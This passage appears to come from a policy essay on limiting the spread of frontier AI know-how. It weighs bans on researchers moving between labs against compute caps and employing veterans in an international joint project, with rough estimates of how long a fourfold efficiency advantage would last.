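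The veterans could also match everyone else's best permitted model with only 250 chips, which fit into 32 ordinary servers. Inspectors who look only for clusters of 500 chips or more would miss a cluster that small. To cancel out the veterans' advantage, governments would have to cut the cap to a quarter of its size for everyone, including universities and companies that have no veterans, so restricting the veterans could be less burdensome.

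A strict enough cap would also stop companies from using money to make up for missing know-how. If it limits how many chips each company may own, outsiders can't legally run the large experiments that show which ideas still work in a big model, while a veteran may remember the results. A cap on single training runs alone is weaker, because a rich company could still run thousands of smaller experiments.

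With fewer experiments outside the project, public methods would probably also improve more slowly. By the earlier formula, a fourfold advantage lasts about seven months if public methods improve tenfold a year. If the cap slowed that improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the same advantage would last almost three and a half years. The project would have to keep its discoveries secret, since otherwise they would give outsiders better methods.

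The fourfold gain may be too high for a team this small. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable methods help mainly at large scale, and an engineer's experience of keeping 100,000 chips running is of limited use with 1,000. If veterans only doubled a small team's efficiency, it would need half the cap instead of a quarter. But researchers who could no longer get more chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small budgets, though nobody knows how much they would find.

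### Whom the rule would have to cover

A narrow rule covering only people who have led a large training run looks feasible because there are few of them. Nobody has published a count, but the number is probably in the hundreds. Governments could keep track of that many people and pay them well to accept restrictions.

A rule against moving could fail even if only a few people broke it. Suppose it covers 400 people and 95% of them comply. The other 20 could staff four new labs, each with one veteran in each of the five main specialties. Those labs would still need money, chips and a government willing to host them, so not every departure would lead to a new lab. But the rule would have to work much better than ordinary non-compete clauses do.

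A rule that covered only senior staff would leave another gap. Junior engineers who had worked on Samsung's most advanced chips helped spread the technology to its Korean competitors. But a rule for everyone who has worked on a frontier model would cover thousands of people, many of whom know only one part of the job.

Much of the knowledge has also spread too far for a rule to contain. DeepSeek's researchers learnt to train large models, apparently without having worked at a frontier lab, and several other Chinese companies have come close to the frontier. A rule that applied only to Americans and Europeans would not affect any of them, so China would have to take part. Anyone could still read the published recipes and use open-weight models that people had already downloaded. AI agents' logs now record some of what used to be in researchers' memories, and restrictions on people don't protect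 those logs.

A ban could backfire, because a researcher who can't legally work in her field has less to lose by accepting a secret offer and may feel less loyalty to the governments that ended her career. A ban would also waste talent that could help make AI systems safer. It would restrict some people long after their secrets became public, though their skill in running large projects might still be valuable.

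### Employing the researchers instead

The joint project could avoid much of this waste by employing the researchers itself. It would need veterans in every specialty anyway. Paying 1,000 people $3 million each would cost $3 billion a year, about a sixth of Anthropic's annualised compute spending in the first half of 2026. Those who didn't want to train models could help inspectors, since an experienced engineer might recognise a disguised training run that other inspectors would miss.

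Some people would refuse to join the project at any salary. Researchers care about the freedom to pursue their own approach, and a single project can follow only a few approaches at once. Others would object to the project on principle. Working on the project also keeps people's knowledge current, so someone who left in its third year could take more to a competitor than someone who had spent those years at home.

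An international project would also give researchers from every member country experience of the work. British scientists went home from Los Alamos and helped build a British bomb. If the agreement broke down, each large member might have enough experienced people to start its own programme. The project could reduce this risk by letting few people see every stage of the work, but researchers would then find it harder to notice problems that involve several stages.

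A rule against moving therefore works best as a supplement to a compute cap and a good job offer. Without a cap, the rule would probably delay the spread of capability by months, which may not be long enough to justify restricting people who have done nothing wrong. If there is a cap, paying people who leave the project to wait before they move would be easier to defend than a permanent ban, which would also raise serious legal questions about the rights to choose one's work and leave one's country.

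How long researchers would have to wait would depend on how fast public methods were improving. If those methods improved tenfold a year, they would overtake a fourfold advantage well within twelve months, so a one-year wait like DeepMind's would be long enough for that part of a researcher's know-how. If they improved 1.5-fold a year, the researcher would still be 2.7 times as efficient as the public methods after a year. Governments would then have to pay people to wait several years or accept that some of the advantage would spread.
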